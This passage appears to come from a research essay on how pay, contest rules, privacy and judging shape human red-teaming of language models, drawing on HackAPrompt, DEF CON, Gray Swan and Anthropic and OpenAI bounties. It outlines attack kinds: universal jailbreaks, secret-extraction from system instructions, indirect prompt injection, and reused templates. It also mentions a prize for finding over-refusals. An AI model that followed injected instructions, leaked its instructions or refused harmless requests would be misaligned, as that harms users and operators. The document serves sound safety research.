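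Bonuses had no significant overall effect when 220 workers transcribed handwriting or when 400 transcribed accented speech. Ho and colleagues argue that the effect of bonuses depends on whether extra effort improves the result. Workers who spent longer proofreading found more mistakes, about 0.42 per additional minute, but time and accuracy were not significantly related in the two transcription tasks. This is a correlation across only four tasks, though it makes sense that money can't help someone transcribe speech they can't understand.

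More effort usually improves red-teaming results, since every new attempt is another chance to succeed, but it won't always help when red-teamers lack expertise. Li and colleagues' red-teamers had less success with biological questions even without a time limit, and a bigger bonus wouldn't have given them more knowledge of biology. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small, cheap pilot with fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better.

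In Bartolo and colleagues' question-writing experiment, which is closer to red-teaming, workers without AI suggestions fooled the target model about three times as often when they earned a bonus for it. But the workers who could earn the bonus were also given the goal of fooling the model, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to money.

### Repeating a success or looking for a new one

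These experiments measured how well people did an assigned task. Red-teamers also choose what to look for, and an invented example shows how pay can influence that choice.

Suppose a red-teamer knows an attack that takes five minutes and works 60% of the time, while looking for a new kind of failure takes ten minutes per attempt and works 10% of the time. In an hour, the red-teamer can expect 7.2 successes from repeating the known attack or 0.6 from exploring.

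| Reward rule | Expected earnings per hour from repeating | Expected earnings per hour from exploring |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for every success | $36 | $3 |
| $5 for every success, plus $60 for a new kind of failure | $36 | $39 |
| $5 for new kinds of failure only | $0 | $3 |

At a flat $5 per success, repetition earns $36 an hour, while exploration yields 0.6 successes an hour and earns $3. A novelty bonus would have to exceed $55 per success before exploration paid better, because 0.6 × ($5 + $55) = $36. Refusing to pay for repeats would remove the incentive to repeat without a large bonus, but most people would leave if they earned only $3 an hour.

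Even with the $60 bonus, a red-teamer who explores for an hour has a 53% chance of earning nothing. In a session with time for only two attempts, the chance is 81%. Someone who needs a steady income may therefore prefer to repeat the known attack, although exploring pays slightly better on average.

The organiser must also define what counts as new. If a new topic is enough, a red-teamer can collect the bonus by applying the same attack to one topic after another. If only a new method counts, someone has to compare the methods.

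### Flat pay and points against the clock

In its 2022 exercise, Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers a flat $8.50 for each task of five conversations. A worker who finished in twenty minutes earned $25.50 an hour, while one who took thirty minutes earned $17. The pay therefore favoured finishing quickly over looking for failures that were hard to find. Most conversations were short, but that could be because the interface prompted workers for only four turns.

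An advantage of flat pay is that people earn as much for trying something unlikely to work as for repeating a reliable attack. But a familiar attack takes less thought, so a worker in a hurry might use it anyway. Workers could take one task after another, and a small group wrote a large share of the attacks, so that group's habits had more influence on the results. If Ho and colleagues are right about workers' fear of rejection, some may also have rated their own attacks too highly to make their work look acceptable, though this is only a guess.

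At DEF CON in 2023, participants had 50 minutes at a computer and earned points for completing challenges from a list. They knew which failures were worth points, and the time limit gave them a reason to leave a challenge that was taking too long. One challenge was to extract a credit card number hidden in the model's instructions, which probably helps explain why personal and financial data came up more often in the DEF CON conversations than in Anthropic's.

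GSMA, an association of mobile network operators, set a tighter limit. Under the rules of its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, participants try to complete as many tasks as possible in a 25-minute session. Someone who spends the whole session on one hard task misses the chance to do five tasks that take five minutes each. If two people complete the same number, the one with the higher success rate ranks higher, so a failed experiment uses up time and can also lower a participant's rank.

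Rules like these suit an organiser who wants many people to check a list of known concerns. They work poorly for finding failures that take an hour to set up, and they give participants no reason to pursue a serious failure that isn't on the list.

The organisers at DEF CON changed the goal in 2024. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a winner recalls that the organisers wanted major flaws in a language model instead of one-off ways around its safeguards. The grand prize went to the best single submission that the organisers accepted.

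### Short prompts

HackAPrompt, an online competition in 2023, gave people up to ten levels in which to make a model print an exact target phrase. For each level they solved, they scored:

**level number × (10,000 − number of tokens in the prompt)**

The organisers doubled the score for solving a level with ChatGPT instead of the weaker model on offer, except at level 10.

At level 5, cutting a working prompt from 500 tokens to 50 raises the score from 47,500 to 49,750, a gain of less than 5%. Solving level 6 with a 500-token prompt adds 57,000 points. Contestants therefore had a strong reason to solve more levels first and shorten their prompts later. Once several contestants had solved the same levels with the same models, their scores differed only because of prompt length, and the leading contestants cut working prompts down to a few tokens.

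Such prompts show how little text is enough to make a model fail, but they can mislead readers about how people normally attack one, because someone outside the contest gains nothing by shortening an attack that already works. Requiring an exact phrase also made scoring simple, but it meant that no other kind of failure counted.

The security company Pangea also rewarded short prompts in a $10,000 contest in March 2025, in which players tried to get a chatbot to reveal secret phrases. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) reports nearly 330,000 prompts and more than 300 million tokens, or about 900 tokens per prompt. If the token count covers only what players wrote, the reward did not keep ordinary attempts short. Players may have used long prompts to find an attack that worked and shortened only the successful ones, which would also fit the incentives in HackAPrompt.

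### One method for many questions

Anthropic offered much larger rewards to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for help with dangerous weapons. It promised up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, in this case a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

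That is about 16 hours per person. If a participant had a 2% chance of winning $15,000, the expected reward was $300, or about $18 an hour. People who thought their chances were lower had little financial reason to stay, although some probably enjoyed the problem or wanted the credit. A large bounty therefore encourages persistence mainly among people who are confident in their ability.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the system online with eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Within about a week, four people had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The version of the system and the group of participants had changed along with the prizes, so the results are weak evidence of the new prizes' effect.

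Both rules made sense for finding the failure that worried Anthropic most, a general method that someone could use repeatedly. But the top prizes gave people much less reason to look for an attack that works on only one question. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the first test is therefore only partly reassuring to a developer concerned about a single dangerous answer.

### A separate bounty for each task

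OpenAI designed a bounty that rises with difficulty. It had trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the instructions of a service's operator when a user's message conflicts with them, and wanted to test whether people could still get around those instructions. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), 127 workers in the United States attacked the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its replies. The 19 types of task included getting the model to reveal a secret PIN.

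Each worker attacked ten combinations of system and task type, with a different task type each time. Besides their base pay, workers could earn a share of a bounty for each combination. OpenAI put in $30 for every worker assigned to the combination and split the total among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510.

The calculation below uses the published success rates to estimate what the bounty was worth to an average worker. It assumes that all 17 workers have the same independent chance of success and that nobody receives the bounty if all of them fail. For comparison, the last column shows a flat payment of $83 per success, which would be worth the same as the bounty on the original model.

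| System | Success rate | Expected winners out of 17 | Expected reward from a shared $510 | Expected reward at $83 per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2% | 6.2 | $30 | $30 |
| Trained model | 11.7% | 2.0 | $26 | $10 |
| Trained model with monitor | 7.1% | 1.2 | $21 | $6 |

If every success paid the same amount, a worker would expect to earn only a fifth as much from the hardest system as from the easiest. Splitting a fixed bounty among those who succeed removes most of that difference, because fewer people share the bounty on a hard task. OpenAI therefore didn't need to know in advance which tasks would be hard.

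Guo and colleagues say they designed the rule to make people try hard on hard tasks. Workers made an average of 33 attempts per task on the original model, 52 on the trained model and 43 on the trained model with the monitor. The researchers interpret the increase from 33 to 52 as greater effort. Some of the increase could arise because people who succeed early can stop. Early stopping wouldn't explain why attempts fell when the monitor made success rarer still, so some workers may have given up sooner. Everybody worked under the same rule, so we can't tell how many attempts they would have made for flat pay.

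The researchers also wanted to discourage workers from sharing their methods, because sharing would make individuals look more capable than they were. A sole winner who helps one colleague succeed receives $255 instead of $510. With a flat payment per success, helping a colleague would not reduce a worker's pay. The paper doesn't measure how much workers shared.

OpenAI controlled which tasks people attacked by assigning the combinations, but the results cover only 804 worker-task pairs, while 127 workers with ten tasks each would produce 1,270. If people skipped tasks they expected to fail, the success rates would be too high. The bounty depended on whether a worker succeeded, so a second method for the same combination earned nothing extra. An organisation that wanted to know how many ways a model can fail would need to reward additional methods too.

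### Prize competitions on AI agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests with several kinds of prize. Its largest contest of 2025, the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, covered AI agents, which can take actions such as making purchases or looking up records. A "break" is a successful attack, and a "behaviour" is one of the failures on the organisers' list. The contest rules divide the $171,800 in prize money as follows.

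| Prize | Total | How participants earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Breaking the most behaviours in a weekly wave, or making the most breaks overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | An equal share for every break |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | Being the first to break every behaviour in a wave on one model |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Finding the most distinct cases in which a model refuses a harmless request |
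| New participants | $5,000 | Making a first break, for the first 50 newcomers |

Participants could get credit only once for breaking a given model on a given behaviour, but they could use the same method on many models and behaviours and get credit each time. Only the over-refusal prize, 6% of the money, required a participant's entries to be meaningfully distinct from each other regardless of model or behaviour.

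In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and achieved more than 62,000 breaks. They found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on at least five behaviours and two models. With only the harmful request changed, one template worked on 58%, 50% and 45% of behaviours on three Google models, and on 33% for each of two others. Since the contest had 44 behaviours, that comes to about 96 breaks from one template.

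OpenAI had a separate bounty for each combination, so a success on a hard one was worth more. Gray Swan instead divided each shared pool equally among all breaks, easy or hard. In its example, 3,000 breaks in a $15,000 pool would be worth $5 each. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted, so each could be worth as little as $1. Participants therefore had a reason to move quickly through the easiest targets, although the first-break bounties gave the fastest participants a reason to finish every behaviour on a difficult model.

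In a later Gray Swan contest on *indirect prompt injection*, participants chose their own targets. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 and made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. The interface listed the models alphabetically under random names, so the default target varied from person to person. Even so, the easiest model to break, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received 19,600 attempts, and the hardest, Claude Opus 4.5, received 12,000.

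This pattern fits the idea that people target models they are likely to break, but it could have other causes, and most models had a similar number of attackers. Which models people target matters because attacks on strong models were more informative. Those that broke Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. If every break earns the same reward, people have too little reason to look for the attacks developers would learn most from.

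Dziemian and colleagues also found templates that contestants had reused with minor changes. One person made 63 successful attacks with the most widely used template, across 21 scenarios and nine models. The five templates they describe account for only 117 attacks, so strict copying was a small part of the total. However, their method looks for nearly identical wording and would miss attacks that reused an idea in different words.

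Microsoft's Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge awarded more points for harder levels and used speed to break ties among the leading teams. An organiser could also offer a prize for the most original attack. That might encourage exploration, but the award would depend on the judges' taste, and participants couldn't easily estimate their chance of winning.

Gray Swan's 2025 rules also banned participants from sharing breaks until 30 days after the contest. The leaderboards and first-break bounties already gave people a reason to keep their methods secret, but competitors sometimes help each other anyway. A participant in the company's first championship recalls in *Gray Swan AI* that contestants shared tips and helped each other with technical problems. This is one person's recollection, and general tips may be much less valuable than a working attack. Still, organisers shouldn't assume that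 contestants found their attacks independently just because the prizes discourage sharing.

Prize money averaged about $86 per participant in both contests, so most people must have taken part for other reasons or for a small chance at a much larger prize. The 2025 contest also offered its top ten participants fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, which would mean more to someone seeking a career in the field than to an expert in medicine or law. Prizes can thus affect which failures a contest finds by influencing who enters.

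Gray Swan has since increased its prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company launched a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week. Matt Fredrikson, its chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. To attract beginners, the new platform offers easier challenges between major contests, training certificates and a route to paid testing work. If these bring in people from other fields, they could improve coverage more than a larger prize for the same experts would.

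## Sensitive material, anonymity and playing a role

Even a well-paid red-teamer may not want to type some of the requests that a thorough test needs. To find out whether a chatbot will encourage suicide or write racist propaganda, someone has to ask it to. The organiser usually logs the request, and sometimes a researcher is watching. If people hold back, *a* falls for those topics, and milder wording may lower *p* as well. Survey researchers have worked for decades on the related problem of getting people to admit embarrassing things.

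### Answers to an interviewer and answers to a screen

Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, report an experiment with 339 adults aged 18 to 45 in Cook County, Illinois. An interviewer with a laptop was always present. In one randomly assigned group, the interviewer read the questions aloud and typed the answers. In another, respondents read the questions on the screen and typed the answers themselves. A third group did the same but also heard a recording of each question through earphones. Interviewers had instructions not to look while respondents typed.

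| Share who reported | Interviewer asks | Respondent reads | Respondent reads and listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever using marijuana | 44.8% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| Using marijuana in the past year | 16.2% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| Ever using cocaine | 11.3% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Oral sex in the past five years | 51.5% | 64.6% | 75.3% |
| Anal sex in the past five years | 4.8% | 9.8% | 20.2% |

The differences were significant for lifetime marijuana use and both sexual practices, but not for the other two rows. The estimates are also imprecise. For lifetime marijuana use, the gap between the first and last columns is 21.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 35. Part of the last column's advantage may be due to the faster laptops needed for the recordings and the separate group of interviewers who ran most of those sessions, rather than to privacy.

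More privacy sometimes raised the number of sexual partners people reported and sometimes lowered it. Women reported 66% more lifetime partners on the laptop with earphones than to an interviewer, while men reported about the same number either way. Men who only read the questions reported 10% to 46% fewer partners than men who spoke to an interviewer, depending on the period asked about. Tourangeau and Smith think men exaggerate in front of an interviewer and women leave partners out.

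Just before these questions, some respondents saw statements that disapproved of casual sex, and others saw permissive ones. The interviewer's involvement made a large difference after the disapproving statements but little after the permissive ones.

This experiment could not check whether the higher figure was more accurate. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) compared survey answers with records. They randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web questionnaire, and asked about flattering and unflattering facts. Graduates disclosed more sensitive information on the web than to the telephone interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Results for the automated voice system fell in between.

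The effect of an interviewer is usually smaller than it is for questions about drugs or failed courses. In the Pew Research Center experiment that compared telephone and web answers to 60 questions, the median difference was 5 points. Answers to 21 questions differed by at least 7 points, and at least 16 of those questions concerned matters where people might worry about how they come across, such as their finances, their opinion of a politician or how often they go to church. Among Republicans, 53% gave Hillary Clinton a "very unfavorable" rating on the web, compared with 36% on the telephone. Answers about whether people had read a newspaper or exercised the day before didn't differ significantly, presumably because people don't mind telling a stranger about these things.

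This explanation has exceptions. Questions about happiness and volunteering showed no significant effect, although people might well want to look good on both. The direction of the effect can also differ between groups. White respondents were more likely to say by telephone than on the web that black people face a lot of discrimination (50% versus 37%), while black respondents were less likely to say so by telephone (71% versus 86%). A red-team organiser should therefore be careful about guessing which topics people will avoid, or assuming that everyone will avoid the same ones.

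### Being watched and being identifiable

These experiments mostly test the effect of being watched rather than of being identifiable. Tourangeau and Smith's respondents were never anonymous, since the interviewer came to their address and stayed nearby, but not having to tell the interviewer their answers seems to have made them more open. Pew's telephone interviewers were far away, and people still gave them more polite answers.

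If this carries over to red-teaming, whether anyone can see what people type matters more than whether they work at home or in the organiser's building. An in-person event with private screens could feel more private than a video call from home. The Korean study of stereotypes by Kim and colleagues took place entirely online, but the researchers recorded the sessions and watched participants for signs of distress. One participant said she hesitated to write discriminatory prompts because they conflicted with her values. All 20 participants worked under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether she would have hesitated less in private.

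Identifiability also matters after the session. Someone who later finds a red-teamer's name on a request for racist jokes may not know that the person was doing a job. Anthropic collected its 2022 data anonymously, which should have reduced this worry. But as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge, anonymity also prevented them from examining whether workers' backgrounds affected which attacks they tried or how well those attacks worked. An organiser who wants to know whether the crowd has missed some group's concerns needs at least some information about who wrote what.

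*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models around the time ChatGPT appeared, many of whom shared their results online. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, with some concern about harm. Anonymity would have deprived them of credit for their discoveries. But one person who had talked about subjugating AI agents later asked the researchers not to put his name on the remark.

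Inie and colleagues recruited first among the most active participants in online discussions, so we can learn little from the interviews about people who tried an attack and kept quiet, or never dared to try. The researchers also approached twelve practitioners who weren't men, and only four agreed to an interview. This could have many causes, but an exercise that relies on people comfortable attacking models in public may recruit a narrow group.

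### Warnings and the freedom to avoid topics

Ganguli and colleagues let workers stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material instead of directing them to specific sensitive subjects. Reviewers later tagged a sample of 1,000 attempts by topic. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common tags, while child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were less common.

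This could be because workers avoided the most disturbing subjects, or because they followed the example topics, which mentioned offensive views and crime but not self-harm or child abuse. The data can't separate these explanations, because a worker who thinks of self-harm and decides against it leaves the same record as one who never thinks of it.

A red-teaming tool could offer topics one at a time with a button to decline, so that the organiser can see how many people avoid each one. If 60% declined the topic of self-harm, for example, the organiser could look for another way to test it. Anthropic built something similar for reviewers, who saw a preview of each harmful conversation and could skip it. Reviewers need this option as much as attackers do, but a failure that every reviewer skips will never be judged.

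It is hard to predict how a content warning affects red-teamers who read it and continue, because it could make some more cautious and others less so. The closest evidence is probably Tourangeau and Smith's finding that disapproving statements increased the effect of an interviewer. But those statements criticised a kind of behaviour, whereas a content warning can also reassure red-teamers that the organiser expects ugly material and won't blame them for it.

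Warnings and screening also affect who takes part. Kim and colleagues advertised the risk of offensive content, heard from 117 interested people and excluded seven who showed possible signs of trauma. Excluding them was responsible, but it may also have removed people who knew a good deal about the harm in question. A larger exercise that screens in the same way should at least consider this possible loss.

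### Distress among red-teamers

In late 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* described the empirical research on red-teamers' psychological health as sparse. It drew attention to *moral injury*, the distress people feel after violating their moral code, whether by acting or by failing to act. Red-teamers have to imagine harmful material and help produce it, whereas content moderators mostly look at material other people made.

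In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this active role carries risks of its own. They cite reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers, and a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The stress was weaker when they communicated with her only through text, which is the condition most like red-teaming a chatbot. The comparison is also imperfect because the woman was playing a victim, which a chatbot asked for a racist joke usually isn't doing.

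Kim and colleagues measured distress before and after 45 minutes of red-teaming. Participants' self-rated distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, and their negative feelings by about 1.0. Their regard for their own group fell by about half a standard deviation, but their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

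The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase in negative feelings could come from 45 minutes of hard and often frustrating work. Participants who found the task more frustrating had larger increases. The task also differed from most red-teaming because participants had to make a chatbot insult people like themselves.

Anthropic's workers, by contrast, said they enjoyed the task and reported few negative emotions. The difference could be due to the topic, the country, the length of the session or the survey questions. It could also be because Anthropic's workers were free to avoid anything that upset them, while the Korean participants had a single assigned topic. The well-being survey that Ganguli and colleagues describe most fully was for the reviewers. It was optional and came only after ten tasks, so it would have missed anyone who quit before then.

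The Korean study gives some reason to doubt that distressed people search less. Fourteen participants said 45 minutes was too short, and only one asked to stop early. One participant made eight attacks, about twice the average, despite feeling more relieved when the chatbot refused to discriminate than when an attack succeeded. Several drew on memories of discrimination that they had previously tried not to think about. But all the participants had volunteered to attack this stereotype, and many felt they were protecting others like themselves. People who have no such reason to continue, or who can quietly switch to an easier subject, may behave differently.

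### Writing as oneself or as a character

Some red-teamers ask for harmful content as themselves, and others ask as a character they invent. Deng and colleagues observed both in their study of a tool that rewrites prompts to fit a persona. Ten of the 11 practitioners described themselves in at least one persona, and the other preferred a fictional character. The researchers report that people were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote a persona in the first person, and more willing to push into sensitive areas in the third. One participant explained that "writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back."

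This finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from think-aloud sessions, in which people explained their thoughts to a researcher as they worked, so they were observed throughout, which might have made some of them reluctant. The paper doesn't report how often people held back in each case. Participants also chose which kind of persona to write and when, so the personas weren't randomly assigned.

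A more specific problem is that the two kinds of persona differed in content. When people wrote about themselves, they mentioned hobbies such as cooking and hiking. Their invented characters, such as a multilingual spy who had worked undercover in Moscow, had more useful skills, and some came with ready-made methods of manipulation. It is easier to build a dangerous request around a spy than around a rock climber who works on AI safety.

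In the researchers' simulation, an AI attacker wrote the prompts, so embarrassment couldn't explain the results, and generated expert personas still succeeded more often than generated ordinary users. This gives some idea of how much the content could matter, but it doesn't rule out that writing "I" also affects people. A fair test would give everyone the same character, goal and target model, and randomly assign half of them to write "I am a chemistry teacher" and the other half "Maria is a chemistry teacher".

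If the effect is real, personas would be an easy way to get more attempts on uncomfortable topics. The attempts might be less realistic, since Deng and colleagues warn that third-person personas could lead people away from the experiences of actual users. A developer who wants to know how a model responds when an ordinary lonely person asks about suicide won't learn much from a red-teamer playing a spy.

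Playing a character may not protect the writer either. Pendse and colleagues treat role-playing a malicious user as a source of harm, and some of the Korean participants felt guilty about voicing prejudices they didn't hold or claiming experiences that belonged to other people. This doesn't necessarily contradict what the practitioners said, because describing a bigot from outside is a different task from spending an hour trying to think like one. A tool's "write as a character" option could mean either task, and none of these studies compared them.

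### How far the comparison with surveys holds

A survey question about cocaine use has a true answer, and if a more private method produces more admissions, the extra ones are probably true. Kreuter and colleagues could check the admissions in their study against records. Red-teaming has no correct number of attempts, so if private sessions produced twice as many about self-harm, the organiser would have better coverage of that topic but not a more accurate count. Whether the extra attempts are worth having depends on how dangerous a failure on self-harm would be and how much the organiser already knows about it.

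Survey respondents also risk revealing something about themselves, while red-teamers have permission to misbehave, and a disgusting prompt is evidence that they are doing their job. This should make them much less inhibited than someone answering a survey about sex, and it could even reverse the effect of an audience. Men in Tourangeau and Smith's experiment seem to have reported more sexual partners to an interviewer because they expected a high number to impress. At a hacking contest, the person who gets the most outrageous output may well impress the room, and being watched would then lead to more extreme attempts, at least on subjects that the audience finds funny or clever.

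So the survey evidence doesn't support a general prediction that red-teamers do less when someone is watching. It supports that prediction even less for attempts to elicit arithmetic mistakes or wrong medical doses, which are more like the survey questions about newspapers. Anonymity also may not always help, since some people work harder when they can take credit.

People who can choose their own topics will probably under-search those that stay uncomfortable even with permission to explore them, and this prediction holds up best. A contestant is unlikely to win admiration for getting a chatbot to describe the abuse of a child, and in many countries some of that material would be illegal whoever asked for it. The low numbers for these topics in Anthropic's sample fit the prediction but have other explanations. An experiment to test it would have to vary privacy while keeping the available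 topics the same.

Privacy might not solve the problem even there. People who fill in a questionnaire on their own avoid an interviewer's judgement, but they can still judge themselves. Pendse and colleagues describe content moderators who came to feel that being able to do the work meant something was wrong with them. The participant who couldn't write "I" seems to have had a similar difficulty. If red-teamers hold back because the words conflict with their values, hiding their names will help less than it helped people admit to smoking marijuana.

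### Protection and lost coverage

When red-teamers can avoid topics they dislike, those topics may get very few attempts, which can easily miss a real weakness. A developer who reads "no self-harm failures found" needs to know how many attempts concerned self-harm.

Requiring everyone to cover a sensitive topic would spread the work but expose people who have good reasons to refuse. Asking for volunteers is better, although it concentrates the work. If an organiser needs 200 attempts, 40 people would make five each, but ten volunteers would have to make twenty each, and the results would depend more on those ten people's habits. The organiser could limit how many attempts each person makes in a day and bring in specialists who already work with the subject. AI attackers could take over some of the most disturbing material, provided people still supply the ideas the AI would miss.

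Some measures that protect red-teamers also reduce their privacy. Monitoring a session for distress means that someone is watching it. The professionals whom Ganguli and colleagues consulted recommended building a community among workers, and Anthropic set up a group chat where reviewers could talk to each other and to the research staff. Such a chat helps people cope, but it also reveals to them who the other reviewers are. A reasonable compromise is to give participants somewhere to talk about the work without showing their individual transcripts to colleagues, and to let them choose whether a researcher watches live or checks in at agreed times.

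Where these aims conflict, it makes sense to protect the red-teamer and accept the gap in coverage, as long as the organiser records it. Someone else can test the neglected topic later, but nobody can undo the distress of having read a disturbing transcript.

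## How failures are reported and judged

After a red-teamer gets a model to misbehave, the failure counts only if they notice it and report it through a form (*r* in the five-factor model) and a judge accepts it (*j*).

### What report forms ask for

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. Most reports to these systems come from outside an organised exercise, but the systems' designers face the same choices as a red-team organiser. The forms range from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accept anonymous reports. Some systems take only security vulnerabilities, others take only incidents that have already happened, and Google's bounty programme sends people with complaints about harmful content to a different channel. How many failures of a given kind an organisation records therefore depends partly on whether it has a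 form for them.

People who file reports told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted few obstacles, while people who receive them wanted detail. Most forms ask only for the model's name, although one model may have several versions and appear in several products. If the developer tests the wrong version, a real failure may look like a false report. The researchers built a form with six required fields and many optional ones, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports.

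Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports also state how often the bad output appears. Red-teamers would then have to show that the model tends to fail, and one bad reply would no longer be enough.

### The 2024 contest at DEF CON

DEF CON's 2023 contest gave points for single examples of bad behaviour. AI Village, which organised the contest, argued that a developer can dismiss any single example because no model is right every time. In August 2024 it asked participants for evidence of a tendency instead. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024), 495 people took part and filed 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

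Each report contained prompts, the model's replies and an argument that the replies contradicted the *model card*, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Judges from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation, graded the reports on three criteria from AI Village's *Rubric*: whether the report showed a violation of the card, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and whether the evidence was sound.

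When reports are judged against the model card, failures that the card already discloses don't count. If the card states that the model refuses 95% of toxic questions, one toxic answer in twenty is expected, however nasty it is. This standard favours failures in areas that the card leaves out. The prize for the best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at CSET, who showed that OLMo would give legal advice, which the card didn't mention, and summarise laws that don't exist. The organisers had deliberately written a card with ambitious claims and few details, and a more cautious card would have left fewer flaws to find in the same model.

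The judges also required stronger proof for behaviour that published tests already covered. This favours new subjects but makes it harder to show that an existing test is wrong.

Before the contest, AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* suggested looking for risky uses such as medical advice, and warned that a small collection of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) would not interest the judges. Most participants attacked the safeguards anyway. They may have followed habit rather than the advice, or few of them may have read it. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they showed one example of a known weakness.

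After half a day, the organisers changed the rules. In his account for CSET, Shea-Blymyer remembers a new, harder level on the second day that required hundreds of samples, but AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* describes the new tier as the easier one. The new tier paid $50 for a single prompt that violated the card, while the bounty for showing that the card needed to change rose from $50 to $500. The judges reviewed the earlier reports and paid more than 20 of the small bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. By the second day, they had stopped accepting jailbreaks in the $50 tier because people could mass-produce them.

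The demand for more samples is statistically sound. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a card should change if a model that supposedly refuses 95% of toxic questions refuses only 90% of those about left-handed people. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this difference about 13% of the time with 20 independent replies and about 86% of the time with 200.

But this rule favours failures that are quick to reproduce with short prompts, and excludes those that take a long time to set up. Dustin Farley, who won the prize for the best body of work, recalls in *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that the judges wanted at least 20 different prompts and recommended more than 100. One of his reports failed because he ran out of time to count the results.

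The rule also changes what the contest data contain. The judges told Shea-Blymyer he needed 20 prompts when he had eight that reliably produced false legal information. He wrote 12 more, mostly by asking about other invented legal documents. The additional prompts made his case stronger, but the number of legal failures in the data now partly reflects the 20-prompt minimum.

Shea-Blymyer also reports that the organisers began requiring submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading languages such as Japanese and Korean. His own first bounty was for an attack that switched between languages, so the rule excluded a type of failure that participants had already found. The rule reduces *j* to zero for such reports and presumably lowers *a* too, since people have little reason to try attacks they can't submit.

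The judges were limited by their expertise as well as by language. McGregor and colleagues needed legal experts for some reports, and think they could judge all 200 partly because the participants had similar backgrounds. They suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. This would be honest with users, but bad answers in that area might then count as misuse of the model rather than flaws in it.

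The form had no field in which participants could mark each reply as safe or harmful, so they had to explain their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues think adding one would be the most powerful improvement the organisers could make. The software did log every prompt and reply, which let the judges check whether someone had reported only the failures. Spot checks found several reports whose claims did not match the data.

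### Eight judges for the same replies

According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the judges at DEF CON worked nonstop through the weekend to read every report by hand. Larger exercises usually rely on software for judging, which requires a definition of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

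They then applied eight automated judges from these papers to the same 1,040 replies, which Llama-2 and Llama-3 gave to an automated attack called GCG. The first author also labelled every reply by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. The table shows six of the judges. "Missed" and "false alarms" are differences from the human labels.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Missed | False alarms |
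|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-2 look more vulnerable, while OpenAI Moderation makes Llama-3 look more vulnerable. Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels show almost no difference between the models.

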